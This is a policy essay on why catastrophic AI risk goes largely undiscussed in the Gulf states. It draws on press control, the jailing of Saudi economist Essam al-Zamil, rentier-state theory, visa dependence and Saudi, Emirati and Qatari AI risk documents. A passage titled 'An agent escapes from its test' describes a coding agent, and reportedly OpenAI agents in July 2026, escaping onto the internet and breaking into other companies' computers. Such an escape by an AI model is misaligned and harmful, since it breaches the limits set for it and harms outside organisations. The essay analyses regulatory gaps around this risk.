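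Press control therefore explains the lack of investigations well, but it is less good at explaining why hardly anyone publishes milder criticism. Emirati newspapers regularly print complaints about rents, school fees and traffic, all of which involve government policy, so a respectful writer has some room to find fault with a public service. A columnist could praise the plan for AI agents and then ask who will switch them off if something goes wrong. Editors may, perhaps rightly, consider a project that the country's rulers have personally promoted more sensitive than traffic. It is also possible that few writers have offered them such a column, because people who renew a licence through an AI agent, unlike drivers stuck at a junction, usually don't notice a problem.

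## The arrest of a Saudi economist and the shortage of domestic critics

A columnist would probably be safe politely asking who will switch off a ministry's AI agents, but an expert who disputed the figures behind a ruler's flagship project would be taking a much larger risk. In 2017, the Saudi economist Essam al-Zamil publicly doubted the valuation of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, before a planned sale of its shares. The authorities arrested him that September, and he is serving 15 years in prison. He was writing about oil, but Aramco now owns almost half of Humain, a Saudi AI company.

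### What al-Zamil argued

In January 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, then deputy crown prince, announced that he would sell 5% of Aramco on international markets. He expected to raise $100 billion, which implied a value of $2 trillion for the whole company, according to Brookings' *The Saudi Aramco IPO breaks records, but falls short of expectations*. The money was meant for Vision 2030, his plan to make the economy less dependent on oil.

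Al-Zamil was well connected. He came from a respected merchant family and had built software businesses, and King Salman had given him an award for young entrepreneurs. A week before his arrest, he travelled to the United States with an official Saudi delegation, according to The New Arab's *Prominent Saudi economist sentenced to 15-years in jail*. He had a column in the Saudi newspaper Mecca until 2017 and about 844,000 followers on Twitter, according to CPJ's *Essam al-Zamil*.

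Aramco pumps the oil, but al-Zamil did not think the company owned the reserves underground. Middle East Eye's *Essam al-Zamil* quotes a video in which he said that $3 trillion equalled more than 20 or 25 years of petroleum revenue. He argued that Aramco could therefore be worth $2 trillion or $3 trillion only if the government was also selling the income from oil still in the ground. In a tweet he soon deleted, he wrote that "the oil is owned by the people" and that such a decision needed everyone's consent.

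He also worried about what would happen if Vision 2030 failed. In a post quoted in The Independent's *Saudi Arabia arrests economist on terror charges*, he wrote that if the kingdom sold its oil for cash and then didn't diversify, it would have neither oil nor a diversified economy. He warned that another part of the plan, pressing companies to replace foreign workers with Saudis, would reduce demand and cause a recession.

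The government shelved the share sale in 2018, and Yahya Assiri, the founder of the London-based Saudi rights group ALQST, took this as an admission that al-Zamil had been right. But the sale went ahead in December 2019, raising $25.6 billion at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Aramco raises $25.6 billion in world's biggest IPO* (2019). Global Finance's *Aramco Sets IPO Record With $2 Trillion Valuation* reports that the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on the second day of trading. These figures weaken the claim that events proved al-Zamil right, but they don't refute him, because the government sold only 1.5% of the company, and only on the Saudi exchange, and a share price can't settle who owns the oil.

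### The charges and the disputed link

Prosecutors charged al-Zamel in October 2018 before the Specialised Criminal Court, which handles terrorism cases. ALQST's *The businessman and economics writer Essam al-Zamel was arrested* (2018) lists 13 charges. They include belonging to the Muslim Brotherhood (an Islamist movement that the kingdom bans), communicating with a Qatari during the Saudi boycott of Qatar, inciting demonstrations, and giving foreign diplomats analysis and information about the kingdom without permission. Others concern speech alone, such as "attacking and discrediting policies and decisions of the State". The court sentenced him on 6 October 2020, and ALQST still lists him as held in al-Ha'ir prison in Riyadh.

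None of the 13 charges mentions Aramco. Officials presented the September 2017 arrests of dozens of clerics, academics and writers as a security operation. Okaz published a statement from the State Security Presidency saying a group was engaged in "intelligence activities" for foreign parties. The foreign minister said the detainees were promoting extremism and had taken foreign money, according to Arab News' *Detainees were pushing ‘extremist agenda,’ Saudi foreign minister claims* (2017).

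Al-Zamil's supporters reject these accusations but disagree about the real motive. Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that the authorities had detained him for questioning the projections for the share sale. Assiri thought his support for human rights had made him a target. The activist account Prisoners of Conscience said he was sentenced for failing to publicise a conversation with the crown prince on Snapchat. CPJ writes only that the arrest "may be connected" to the Aramco tweets, which it could not find even as screenshots.

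The Aramco posts were probably part of the reason for al-Zamil's arrest. He published them shortly beforehand, and the charge of discrediting state decisions fits them well. But the authorities arrested many people that month who had no known opinion on Aramco, and CPJ says some had merely failed to endorse the boycott of Qatar. Al-Zamil might well have gone to prison even if he had never mentioned the share sale.

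This uncertainty may make the case more frightening to other experts. If a court had convicted him for a particular claim about oil reserves, economists would know which claim to avoid. As it is, nobody can tell whether the problem was his subject, his large audience, his foreign contacts or his politics, so a cautious person will avoid all of them.

### Could someone say the same about Humain?

A Saudi engineer who doubted Humain's safety would be in a similar position. The crown prince, who led the Aramco sale, also chairs SDAIA, the AI authority. According to Zalayat's analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (2026), Humain answers directly to him and aims to copy Aramco's control of its whole industry. Useful criticism would also require figures and inside knowledge, such as how often a model had failed its tests. The Saudi scholar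 Madawi al-Rasheed told The Independent that the authorities mind insults less than an educated critic with statistics. If she is right, the state would tolerate a columnist who repeats an American's estimate of extinction risk but not an engineer who publishes Humain's test results.

Al-Zamil, however, claimed that the people owned the oil and had a right to be consulted, which is a claim about who should rule. A safety engineer could make a purely technical case for more testing and present it as loyal advice. AI risk also has no connection with the Muslim Brotherhood or Qatar. Al-Zamil's case makes it likely that hostile expert criticism is dangerous in Saudi Arabia, but it does not show how the authorities would treat friendly criticism of AI. It is also weak evidence about the other five states, which have their own rulers and courts.

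However, fear can only explain the silence of people who would otherwise speak. Hardly any of the tens of thousands of Saudis who work with technology seem to have tried to raise catastrophic AI risk, even mildly or anonymously. Rentier-state theory offers a reason why so few would want to.

### From oil income to political quiet

Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political scientist, edited the book that made the theory well known. Rent here means income from owning something valuable rather than from producing something. All economies contain some rent, so *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) reserves the term "rentier economy" for those in which rent predominates and comes from abroad. The foreign origin is essential because a landlord who lives on his neighbours' rent needs them to be productive, while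 a country that sells oil to foreigners can support itself without much domestic industry.

Few people are needed to produce this income. Beblawi estimated that 2% to 3% of the labour force in the Arab oil states produced and distributed the oil, which added 60% to 80% to national output. The money goes straight to governments, and oil made up more than 90% of their budget revenue. Everyone else is involved in spending the money or getting a share of it.

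The government then distributes the money through public jobs, free services, cheap land and contracts. Citizenship becomes a financial asset because foreign companies need local agents and foreign workers need a local sponsor, who can charge for the use of his name. Beblawi describes the result as layers of rentiers with the state at the top. People in such an economy organise to obtain a larger share of the money. A merchant whose fortune depends on a government contract has little reason to join a campaign against the government.

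European rulers had to bargain with the people they taxed, and parliaments grew partly out of that bargaining. A government that collects almost no tax can avoid that bargaining. "With virtually no taxes, citizens are far less demanding in terms of political participation," Beblawi writes. Luciani concluded that such a state doesn't need an economic policy, only a spending policy.

The political scientist Michael Ross later distinguished three effects of oil wealth. In the rentier effect, low taxes and generous spending make people content to leave politics to the rulers. In the repression effect, oil money pays for police and surveillance that stop people who are not content. In the third, oil wealth slows social modernisation. Al-Zamil's case illustrates repression rather than contentment. He even based his argument on the distribution of oil wealth, because a citizen who believes that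 the oil is partly his has a reason to object when the government sells it.

### Late rentierism

By the 2000s the original theory no longer described the Gulf very well. Governments that, under the theory, needed no economic policy were building airlines, ports and financial centres. Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States* keeps the central idea but revises much of the rest. In his account, Gulf rulers avoid democracy but still have to respond to society, partly because growing populations need good jobs. They welcome globalisation selectively and have active development policies, while the state owns or controls the most important companies. They also plan for the end of oil, partly through their sovereign wealth funds.

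Gray wrote this in about 2010, but it describes the AI programmes well. State-owned companies run them, American companies supply the technology, and the rulers expect AI to provide income and prestigious jobs when oil no longer can. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, promised that the kingdom would export data instead of oil. Zalayat argues that the rulers present AI as a way to preserve welfare payments and subsidies. A Saudi who wanted to slow Humain down on safety grounds would therefore seem to threaten his neighbours' future income as well as the crown prince's plans.

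Income from renting out data centres could come to resemble oil income. The customers would be foreign, the centres would employ few people once built, and the state would receive the money. This income wouldn't be pure rent, since chips are expensive and quickly go out of date, but its political effect could be similar.

The taxation step has become weaker. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and the UAE has taxed company profits since 2023. According to the theory, these taxes should have led to more demands for a say in government. No visible movement followed, but Saudi Arabia bans protests, so it is impossible to tell whether people are content or afraid.

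### What Gulf funds own

Gulf governments also own stakes in the companies whose staff issued the warnings of September 2026. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Two months later, MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX joined a later, much larger one. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before Musk's SpaceX absorbed xAI. The size of most of these stakes is not public, because AI companies usually announce the total raised in a round but not what each investor paid.

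Citizens are more likely to question such investments if they think of the money as theirs. Norway also has a huge oil fund, and an independent council publicly recommends which companies the fund should drop on ethical grounds. Politicians argue over its advice. Norwegians also pay high taxes and had a democracy long before they found oil. Qataris have no comparable way to object to the investment in Anthropic, and under the rentier bargain they may not feel entitled to one, because the Qatari fund's profits reach them as a state benefit and not as a return on their own savings.

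### Who raises the alarm elsewhere

In the United States and Britain, the most prominent warnings about AI catastrophe have come from employees of AI labs, well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. Unions and political parties have raised the issue less often, though they can turn a specialist's worry into a public dispute. The Gulf states differ considerably in which of these groups they permit.

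| State | Trade unions | Political parties | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Illegal | Banned | Appointed, advisory |
| UAE | None | Banned | Half appointed, half chosen by selected voters; advisory |
| Qatar | Legal on paper for citizens only | None | Appointed again after a referendum in 2024 |
| Kuwait | Legal, strongest in the oil industry | No legal status, but loose blocs | Elected; the emir suspended it in 2024 |
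| Bahrain | Legal in the private sector | Courts dissolved the main opposition societies in 2016 and 2017 | Elected lower house, appointed upper house |
| Oman | Legal since 2006 | Banned | Elected lower house with limited powers |

The Saudi entries for unions and parties come from Reuters' *Saudi economist who criticised Aramco IPO charged with terrorism* (2018), which also reports that the kingdom bans all public protests.

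No union in Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman is known to have campaigned over AI catastrophe. This is only slight evidence against the idea that the Gulf lacks the necessary organisations, since unions in Europe and America also care mainly about jobs and pay. The absence of independent nonprofit groups probably matters more. American groups that work on extinction risk depend heavily on wealthy private donors. The Gulf has many wealthy people, but their businesses often depend on the state, and associations generally need a government licence. A rich Emirati who wanted to give $10 million to a group that would scrutinise G42 would need to find people willing to register and run it.

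Academics have a similar problem. The Gulf has excellent AI researchers, but most of them work at institutions the state founded and funds, including MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. Hinton could leave Google in 2023 and speak freely because he had a secure reputation and a home in Canada, but a professor in Abu Dhabi who did the same might have to leave the country.

### Staff who need a visa

Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of the UAE and Qatar, roughly two-thirds in Kuwait, about half in Bahrain and around two-fifths in Saudi Arabia and Oman. They are especially important in AI. The UAE had 120,000 people working in AI or related fields in September 2023, four times as many as two years earlier, according to AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* (2024). The country has only about a million citizens, so most of these workers must be foreign.

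This discourages the people most likely to notice that a system is dangerous from speaking out. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and criticise it to an audience of millions without having to leave the country. An Indian or Egyptian engineer who resigned from a Gulf company would usually have a limited time to find another employer before her residence permit ran out, and the other large employers in her field might belong to the same government. If she didn't find one, she would have to leave, and if her children were at school there, her family would have to move too. She would know this before she spoke out, so the company wouldn't need to threaten her.

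The most senior researchers are better protected. The UAE gives many of them ten-year residence permits that don't depend on a particular employer, and they can easily find work abroad, so they have little to lose financially by speaking out. It is therefore somewhat surprising that no prominent researcher has left a Gulf AI company with a public warning like Coxon's. One likely reason is that Gulf companies are not building the most capable models, so their staff have less to be alarmed about. A researcher who worries about superintelligence would also be more likely to work in San Francisco.

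Foreign residents have less reason than citizens to campaign. Except in rare cases, they can't vote or become citizens, and many plan to leave within a few years. If they dislike a government's plans, they can go somewhere else. Economists call this "exit", and they call pressing for change "voice". Even with milder laws, a country with a very large temporary population can expect a lot of exit and little voice.

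A critic who leaves Saudi Arabia may still be in danger. The Saudi authorities arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British business analyst, at Riyadh airport in August 2024 as he was going home from a family visit. Outlook India's *Why Is British National Ahmed Al-Doush Jailed In Saudi Arabia?* reports that his lawyer believes he was questioned about tweets from 2018. A court sentenced him to ten years, and he is now serving a reduced sentence of five, according to Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2026). British travel advice warns that the authorities may consider posts made years ago or in another country.

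Citizens don't need visas, but many work for the state, and journalists in the private sector can lose their jobs too. According to AI Now Institute, Al Roeya, an Emirati newspaper owned by a company of Sheikh Mansour's, dismissed most of its staff in June 2022 after reporting on public discontent over energy prices. Emirati newspapers do print complaints about everyday costs, but this case suggests they can misjudge which ones are safe.

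### The Kuwait test

If distributing oil wealth makes citizens passive, as rentier theory holds, Kuwaitis should have been passive for longer than anyone else in the region. According to Beblawi, Kuwait was probably the first Gulf state to distribute part of its oil wealth. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value.

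Kuwait had the liveliest parliament in the Gulf. In 2008 its members objected that a state company was paying too much for its share of a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American firm Dow Chemical. The government cancelled the deal, and Kuwait later had to pay Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. Al-Zamil, who went to prison, had made much the same kind of argument, that the state had got the price wrong in a huge deal involving its oil industry.

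Gray cites Kuwait's parliament as something the original theory explains badly, and notes that Kuwait's rulers and merchants had common social origins, unlike those of Saudi Arabia. Oil income was high in both countries, so it can't explain why one tolerated such criticism and the other punished it. Political institutions and older relationships between families must explain at least part of the difference. Malik (2017) complains more broadly that research on the region exaggerates the role of oil, and wants to include aid, remittances and government favours to business. That would help explain countries such as Egypt, but would make the theory even less able to distinguish one Gulf state from another.

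Kuwait is a poor test of whether a Gulf parliament would debate AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Members of parliament therefore had about 18 months to discuss modern AI, some of which they lost to an election campaign, and Kuwait had almost no AI programme of its own for them to discuss. They could ask about the sovereign fund, but it committed to the global AI infrastructure fund only after parliament was dissolved.

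A researcher could search the parliamentary record from the extinction statement of May 2023 to the suspension a year later. If members never mentioned the danger, even though they could question ministers about almost anything, indifference or distance would explain Kuwait's silence better than fear. If several members did mention it, the suspension may have ended the Gulf's best chance of a domestic debate. The silence since then is not proof that Kuwaitis are content, because the main place for them to complain has closed.

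The wider objection to rentier theory is that it predicts too much passivity. If oil money made people passive, there would have been no large protests in Bahrain in 2011 and no need to arrest dozens of Saudi intellectuals in 2017. People in the Gulf evidently do object when they care enough. The theory explains the lack of organisations more convincingly than the lack of opinions. In a rentier state such as Kuwait, someone who worries about superintelligence will have trouble finding a group to join, a donor to fund it and a politician who needs their vote.

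### AI as a security project

Some researchers think the money is less important than the security services. The AI Now Institute describes the UAE's AI policy as a security regime, noting that Sheikh Tahnoon is both the chair of G42 and the country's national security adviser. Seloom (2025) argues in *Securitising AI* that AI helps legitimise the governments of Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia and gives them technology for controlling people, such as predictive policing.

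Zalayat adds that Gulf rulers want data centres partly to secure American protection. After the United States did not respond to an Iranian attack on Saudi oil facilities in 2019, they concluded that oil alone would no longer guarantee that protection. They hope that hosting data centres American companies can't do without will give Washington a new reason to defend them. On this view, a campaign to stop a data centre would threaten national defence as well as the economy.

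Al-Zamil's treatment fits the security explanation better than the idea that citizens are content. The State Security Presidency announced the arrests as a blow against foreign intelligence, and prosecutors treated his conversations with diplomats about the economy as a crime. Officials who consider economic analysis sensitive would surely consider a national AI model's test results sensitive too.

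The security account is less good at explaining why people don't discuss the danger of losing control over AI in general terms. Security officials have their own reasons to fear a system that disobeys orders, and a government that put AI in its police or armed forces would want to know about the risk before anyone else. Officials may often discuss it in private. The rentier and security accounts imply different results if one of these states published a serious report on loss of control in its own systems. If oil money were the main cause of the silence, the report would attract little public interest because few organised groups would have a use for it. If secrecy were the main cause, people who had kept quiet would begin to cite the report, since an official document would allow them to talk about the subject.

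## Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and how official documents define risk

Saudi Arabia has published a good deal about what can go wrong with AI in general, though no Gulf government is known to have published a report on how it might lose control of its own AI systems. The main Saudi text is SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("AI Ethics Principles") of September 2023. If it mentions loss of control, Saudi writers have been able to justify discussing the subject by citing an official document for three years.

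SDAIA opened a draft of the principles to public consultation during a summit in Riyadh in September 2022, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). The final text is the first edition according to its Arabic cover, but lawyers often call it the second, as in Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, presumably because they count the draft. A 2019 cabinet resolution gives SDAIA the authority to issue the principles. They apply to every individual and every public, private or non-profit body that develops or adopts AI in the kingdom.

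SDAIA's seven principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. Reliability and safety is the closest to catastrophic risk. SDAIA wants a system to work as its designers intended and not to endanger society or individuals. Its example of danger is a self-driving car that fails to recognise a living being.

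### Four levels of risk

The final version also sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the draft had not done.

| Tier | SDAIA's definition or examples | What the developer or user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk | Spam filters | Nothing, though SDAIA recommends following the principles |
| Limited risk | Technical programs related to function, development and performance | Apply the principles |
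| High risk | High risk to fundamental human rights | Apply the principles, follow the relevant laws, and assess the system before and after checking that it conforms |
| Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods and rights, such as social scoring, exploiting children, or distorting behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm | SDAIA does not allow such systems |

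SDAIA doesn't say who should carry out the assessments for high-risk systems. Its description of the banned tier ends with a reminder to follow the ethics principles and the relevant laws, which makes little sense for systems that nobody is allowed to build. That sentence was probably copied from the tier above.

Each organisation is supposed to appoint people to oversee AI ethics. Its head or chief data officer approves an ethics plan and an annual report, a compliance officer and an AI officer carry out the plan, and an assessor audits the systems. They can refer problems they can't solve to SDAIA.

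*Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, calls SDAIA the enforcement authority for the principles, but SDAIA has given itself few means of enforcing them. It measures compliance among organisations that register voluntarily, and it can reward them with badges. There is no penalty for breaking the principles, even for building a system in the banned tier. In 2024, JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* reported that the kingdom had no AI regulations with the force of law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still lists no AI-specific law in 2026. A company that used AI to exploit children would certainly break other Saudi laws, and prosecutors could punish it under those laws without relying on the AI principles.

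### An agent escapes from its test

Suppose a company in Riyadh is testing an AI agent that writes software. Like OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it gets out onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers.

Before the test, the company would probably have put the agent in the limited-risk tier, which covers technical programs. The high-risk tier is for systems that endanger fundamental human rights, and a coding tool doesn't obviously do that. After the break-in, the agent might belong in a higher tier, especially if it had read people's private data. But SDAIA's examples of banned systems, such as a scheme for scoring citizens, are all things somebody decides to build. Tiers based on a system's purpose don't work well when the system becomes dangerous by doing something nobody wanted.

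The principles do recommend some useful precautions, such as assessing whether the agent could harm outsiders and how badly, testing how it behaves in unexpected situations, and making sure authorised people can intervene. A checklist at the end includes a question about whether the organisation has a strategy for stopping or intervening in the system when it doesn't work as required. This question is the closest SDAIA came to addressing loss of control in 2023. A company that had taken it seriously might have cut the agent off before it did much damage.

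The principles are much less helpful once the agent has escaped. SDAIA tells organisations to record faults and breaches and report them to the competent authorities, but this instruction applies to deployment, the last of its four stages in a system's life. An agent under test is still in the third stage, so the company could argue that it had no duty to report the escape. The security rules deal with protecting a model and its data from intruders, and they don't mention preventing the model from getting into other people's computers. The checklist question also assumes that the system will stop when told to.

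These gaps all stem from SDAIA's definition of an AI system as a set of predictive models and algorithms that analyse data, forecast events or help people make decisions. A system that fits this definition can be biased or wrong, but it doesn't move itself to other computers. The kingdom's Anti-Cyber Crime Law would not easily fill the gap, because it defines unauthorised access as deliberate access by a person.

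Saudi officials have begun to address AI agents in cybersecurity guidance rather than in ethics documents. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* has a separate definition of agentic AI.

### A catastrophe on a scale of 1 to 16

In April 2026 SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risk. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, an English summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists seven categories of risk. One of them, human-machine interaction, includes "loss of human control". This seems to give Saudi writers an official source for the phrase, but it appears beside over-reliance and excessive trust, so SDAIA may mean people who gradually stop checking a machine rather than a machine that resists them. Another category covers systems that do things they were not meant to do and the risks of several systems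 working together, a description that fits the July break-in fairly well.

The framework may not have kept these categories when it launched. Okaz reported a different list at the launch, with headings such as cybersecurity, fairness and transparency that closely follow the ethics principles. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* describes four phases of risk management, while Gowling WLG describes five. SDAIA may have revised the framework between April and the launch.

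Organisations following the April version score each risk by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two numbers.

| Points | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: under 1% | Low |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1% to 10% | Medium |
| 3 | Likely: 10% to 50% | High |
| 4 | Near-certain: 50% or more | Catastrophic: threats to public safety, loss of basic rights or large leaks of sensitive data |

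A total of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic.

Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, more than 10% within a decade, is a good test of this method. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is slightly more than 1% a year, which counts as unlikely and scores 2. Extinction would presumably score the full 4 for impact, and multiplying the two gives 8, a high risk. A medium harm that is almost sure to happen within the year also scores 8. If Hubinger's estimate were 9%, the likelihood would fall to rare and extinction would score 4, a medium risk. In SDAIA's own worked example, a government office uses a language model to help draft memos and reports, and all eight identified risks are also medium.

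Only a catastrophe with at least an even chance of happening within a year would reach the top level. Organisations worldwide use similar grids, which all work poorly for rare disasters. The worst category has no upper limit, so a large data leak and human extinction both get 4 points. The method is sensible for a hospital choosing a chatbot, because the chatbot is unlikely to cause human extinction, but it can't help a government decide how much risk of a national or global catastrophe to accept.

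### The Emirati and Qatari documents

The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (2024) has twelve short principles. The National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy, from the country's Cyber Security Council, sets minimum security requirements for organisations that adopt AI. The table compares SDAIA's 2023 principles with the UAE Government's official summaries of both documents.

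| Subject | SDAIA's principles | UAE Charter | UAE security policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The first principle; developers must prevent or limit it | A principle of its own | Not in the summary |
| Privacy | Personal data only as far as the system needs it | "A top priority" | Compliance with privacy rules |
| Security | Protect data, the model and its weights from intruders | Highest safety standards | The main subject |
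| Human oversight | For irreversible decisions and those about preserving life | To correct errors and bias | For critical decisions |
| Religious and cultural values | The kingdom's cultural values; no discrimination by religion | Ethical values and social standards | Not in the summary |
| Jobs | Continuous assessment of economic effects, without naming jobs | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
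| Loss of control | A strategy for stopping a system that does not work as required | Modifying or removing risky systems | Resilience plans and human oversight |
| Mass-casualty misuse | A general duty to prevent malicious use | Not in the summary | Attacks on AI systems, not attacks using them to kill |
| Security exemptions | None in the final text | None in the summary | None in the summary |

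The charter comes closest to addressing loss of control where it states that the UAE "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". The title of another principle, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", seems to suggest a danger from AI itself, since people usually speak of peaceful coexistence between parties that might otherwise fight. The explanation below the title is milder, stating that technology should improve people's lives "without compromising human security or fundamental rights".

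The closest phrase in the security policy is "ensuring human oversight in critical decision-making". The policy is mostly about protecting AI from attackers, with requirements for access control, security patches and training data. It also requires organisations to report and investigate AI security incidents. Officials evidently had attacks on AI in mind, but they could apply that requirement to an agent that attacked somebody else.

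An older document, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), is non-binding and covers only AI that makes or informs "significant decisions". Its definition of these decisions mentions conflict and war, international relations and the division of power, so it is broad enough to include catastrophic risk. But its examples are of ordinary harms, such as a border camera that mistakes a traveller's tic for suspicious behaviour and a hiring tool that discriminates by name and nationality. The government asks for external audits when AI makes the most critical decisions, but it accepts no responsibility for misuse of its guidelines.

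Qatar has divided the work between several bodies. Its National Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines in 2024 on adopting AI securely. In September 2024 the central bank issued an AI guideline, which includes human oversight, for the financial firms it licenses. The central bank's guideline has more force than SDAIA's principles because a bank depends on its licence. But it is meant to protect customers and the financial system, and a company developing advanced models would not need a banking licence.

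The 2022 draft of Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles let an organisation depart from them to protect the kingdom's vital interests. SDAIA dropped this exception in 2023. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* interprets the change as a sign that SDAIA wants ethics to underpin every AI project. SDAIA may instead have dropped the exception because the security services don't need an exemption from rules that carry no penalty.

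### A study of six national strategies

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the national AI strategies that all six Gulf states published between 2018 and 2024. It also draws on privacy and cybersecurity laws, policy statements, academic work and media reports up to January 2025. It describes a common approach, "soft regulation", in which governments issue guidelines, charters and principles instead of binding rules. This helps companies innovate quickly, but the researchers worry that the standards may be hard to enforce and may amount to "ethicswashing", which means using ethical language to cover for a lack of action.

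Later documents fit this description. In July 2026 the Saudi communications regulator issued *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* ("Awareness guide to adopting AI in technology companies"), which it described as non-binding.

The researchers coded the strategies by theme and used a statistic called TF-IDF to find each country's distinctive words. It multiplies how often a word appears in one document by a number that is larger when fewer other documents contain the word. In their version, a word that makes up 0.5% of one strategy and appears in no other would score 0.005 × 6, or 0.03. If the word also appeared in the other five, it would score only 0.005. This works well for finding what one government emphasises and others don't. It can't detect a subject that all six leave out, because a word that never appears scores zero everywhere. Like the researchers who studied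 Gulf newspapers earlier, these researchers were not checking whether catastrophic risk was missing from the texts.

Albous and colleagues expected outsiders such as campaign groups to have a limited role in Gulf policy, and they conclude that governments should involve them more. They judged a government's openness to outsiders partly by the strength of its data-protection law, reasoning that people need legal rights before they can take part with confidence. This is a weak measure, because a state can protect its citizens' personal data well and still refuse to license a campaign group.

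The study is also criticism from inside the Gulf. Its three researchers work at institutions in Kuwait, Bahrain and Dubai, the last of which is a school of government named after the emirate's ruler. They raised the possibility of ethicswashing under their own names. Academics can evidently question official AI policy in a scholarly paper, at least in general terms and about six governments at once. The three researchers questioned whether the rules have any force, and their summary of the region's challenges is about data, skills and cultural values rather than disasters.

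### UNESCO's forum in Riyadh

Mid-September 2026 was a good time to put catastrophic AI risk on an official Saudi programme. SDAIA and UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, scheduled their Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Riyadh for 14 to 17 September. Amodei's essay appeared two days before the opening, and Okaz printed its column on dependence on AI on the opening day.

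Okaz announced that UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics would include more than 30 sessions and workshops with over 100 speakers. The listed subjects were ethics and governance, responsible innovation, training, international policy, and the challenges of safety, privacy, bias and the digital divide. Extinction and loss of control were not listed, though a session on safety could have included them. According to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to help countries carry out UNESCO's existing recommendation on AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum* said the event reflected "growing international confidence in Saudi Arabia’s standing".

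The announced programme is weak evidence of avoidance. The organisers must have planned the sessions months before Coxon resigned, and they could hardly have rearranged a conference for 194 countries (Riyadh Daily, *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*) over a weekend. The opening speeches and any closing statement would be a fairer test, because officials could still have added a paragraph to those. UNESCO also shares responsibility for the choice of subjects, and it has no obvious reason to protect Humain.

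### Borrowed wording

Gulf officials may have deliberately limited these documents to harms they can manage, such as bias and data leaks, or they may have followed international frameworks that were already limited in this way. The wording gives a good deal of support to the second explanation.

SDAIA's four risk tiers match those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. Both SDAIA and the Commission use spam filters as an example of minimal risk and refer to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. In an appendix, SDAIA's guidance to developers on how a system should sense, plan and act is nearly a translation of a passage in the 2019 guidelines by the Commission's expert group. The UAE's 2022 guidelines reuse a different passage from the same European text, including a warning that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes".

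SDAIA probably took its strongest rule from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021. UNESCO asks that humans make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, and rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. SDAIA makes the same points in the same order. Foreign critics regularly accuse Gulf governments of mass surveillance, so officials drafting a text to protect the state would have been very unlikely to propose a rule against it themselves, but officials adapting UNESCO's text would have found the rule already there.

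The source was more likely UNESCO than the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with its own AI principles. Albous and colleagues list all six Gulf states as taking part in UNESCO's recommendation and none in the OECD's principles. However, Saudi Arabia endorsed a version of the OECD's principles through the G20 in 2019.

An early document from Dubai followed a different model. In 2019 Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital agency, published AI principles that called for ways to govern superintelligence and for close monitoring of AI that improves itself. They resemble principles that AI researchers had drawn up at Asilomar in California two years earlier, which also mentioned superintelligence. Dubai's decision to keep the subject when adapting its model is hard to reconcile with a rule against discussing it.

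However, the Saudi and UAE documents also omit parts of their sources. The European expert group included a short paragraph on possible long-term dangers, with superintelligence in a footnote, and SDAIA used the group's engineering advice but not that paragraph. The UAE's 2022 guidelines kept Dubai's promise to give AI systems human values, but their list of principles doesn't mention superintelligence. Neither omission is strong evidence of a motive, since the European Commission also left out its own experts' paragraph when it proposed a law in 2021.

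Saudi Arabia influences international AI ethics as well as following UNESCO. Okaz reports that Riyadh has an international centre for AI ethics, approved by UNESCO, and that the kingdom takes credit for a charter on AI in the Islamic world. With that influence, it could propose loss of control as a subject for the next forum. The European model has also changed, as the EU's 2024 AI law acknowledges that the most capable models may raise problems of control. SDAIA may be belatedly following that change in its 2026 framework, which mentions losing human control.

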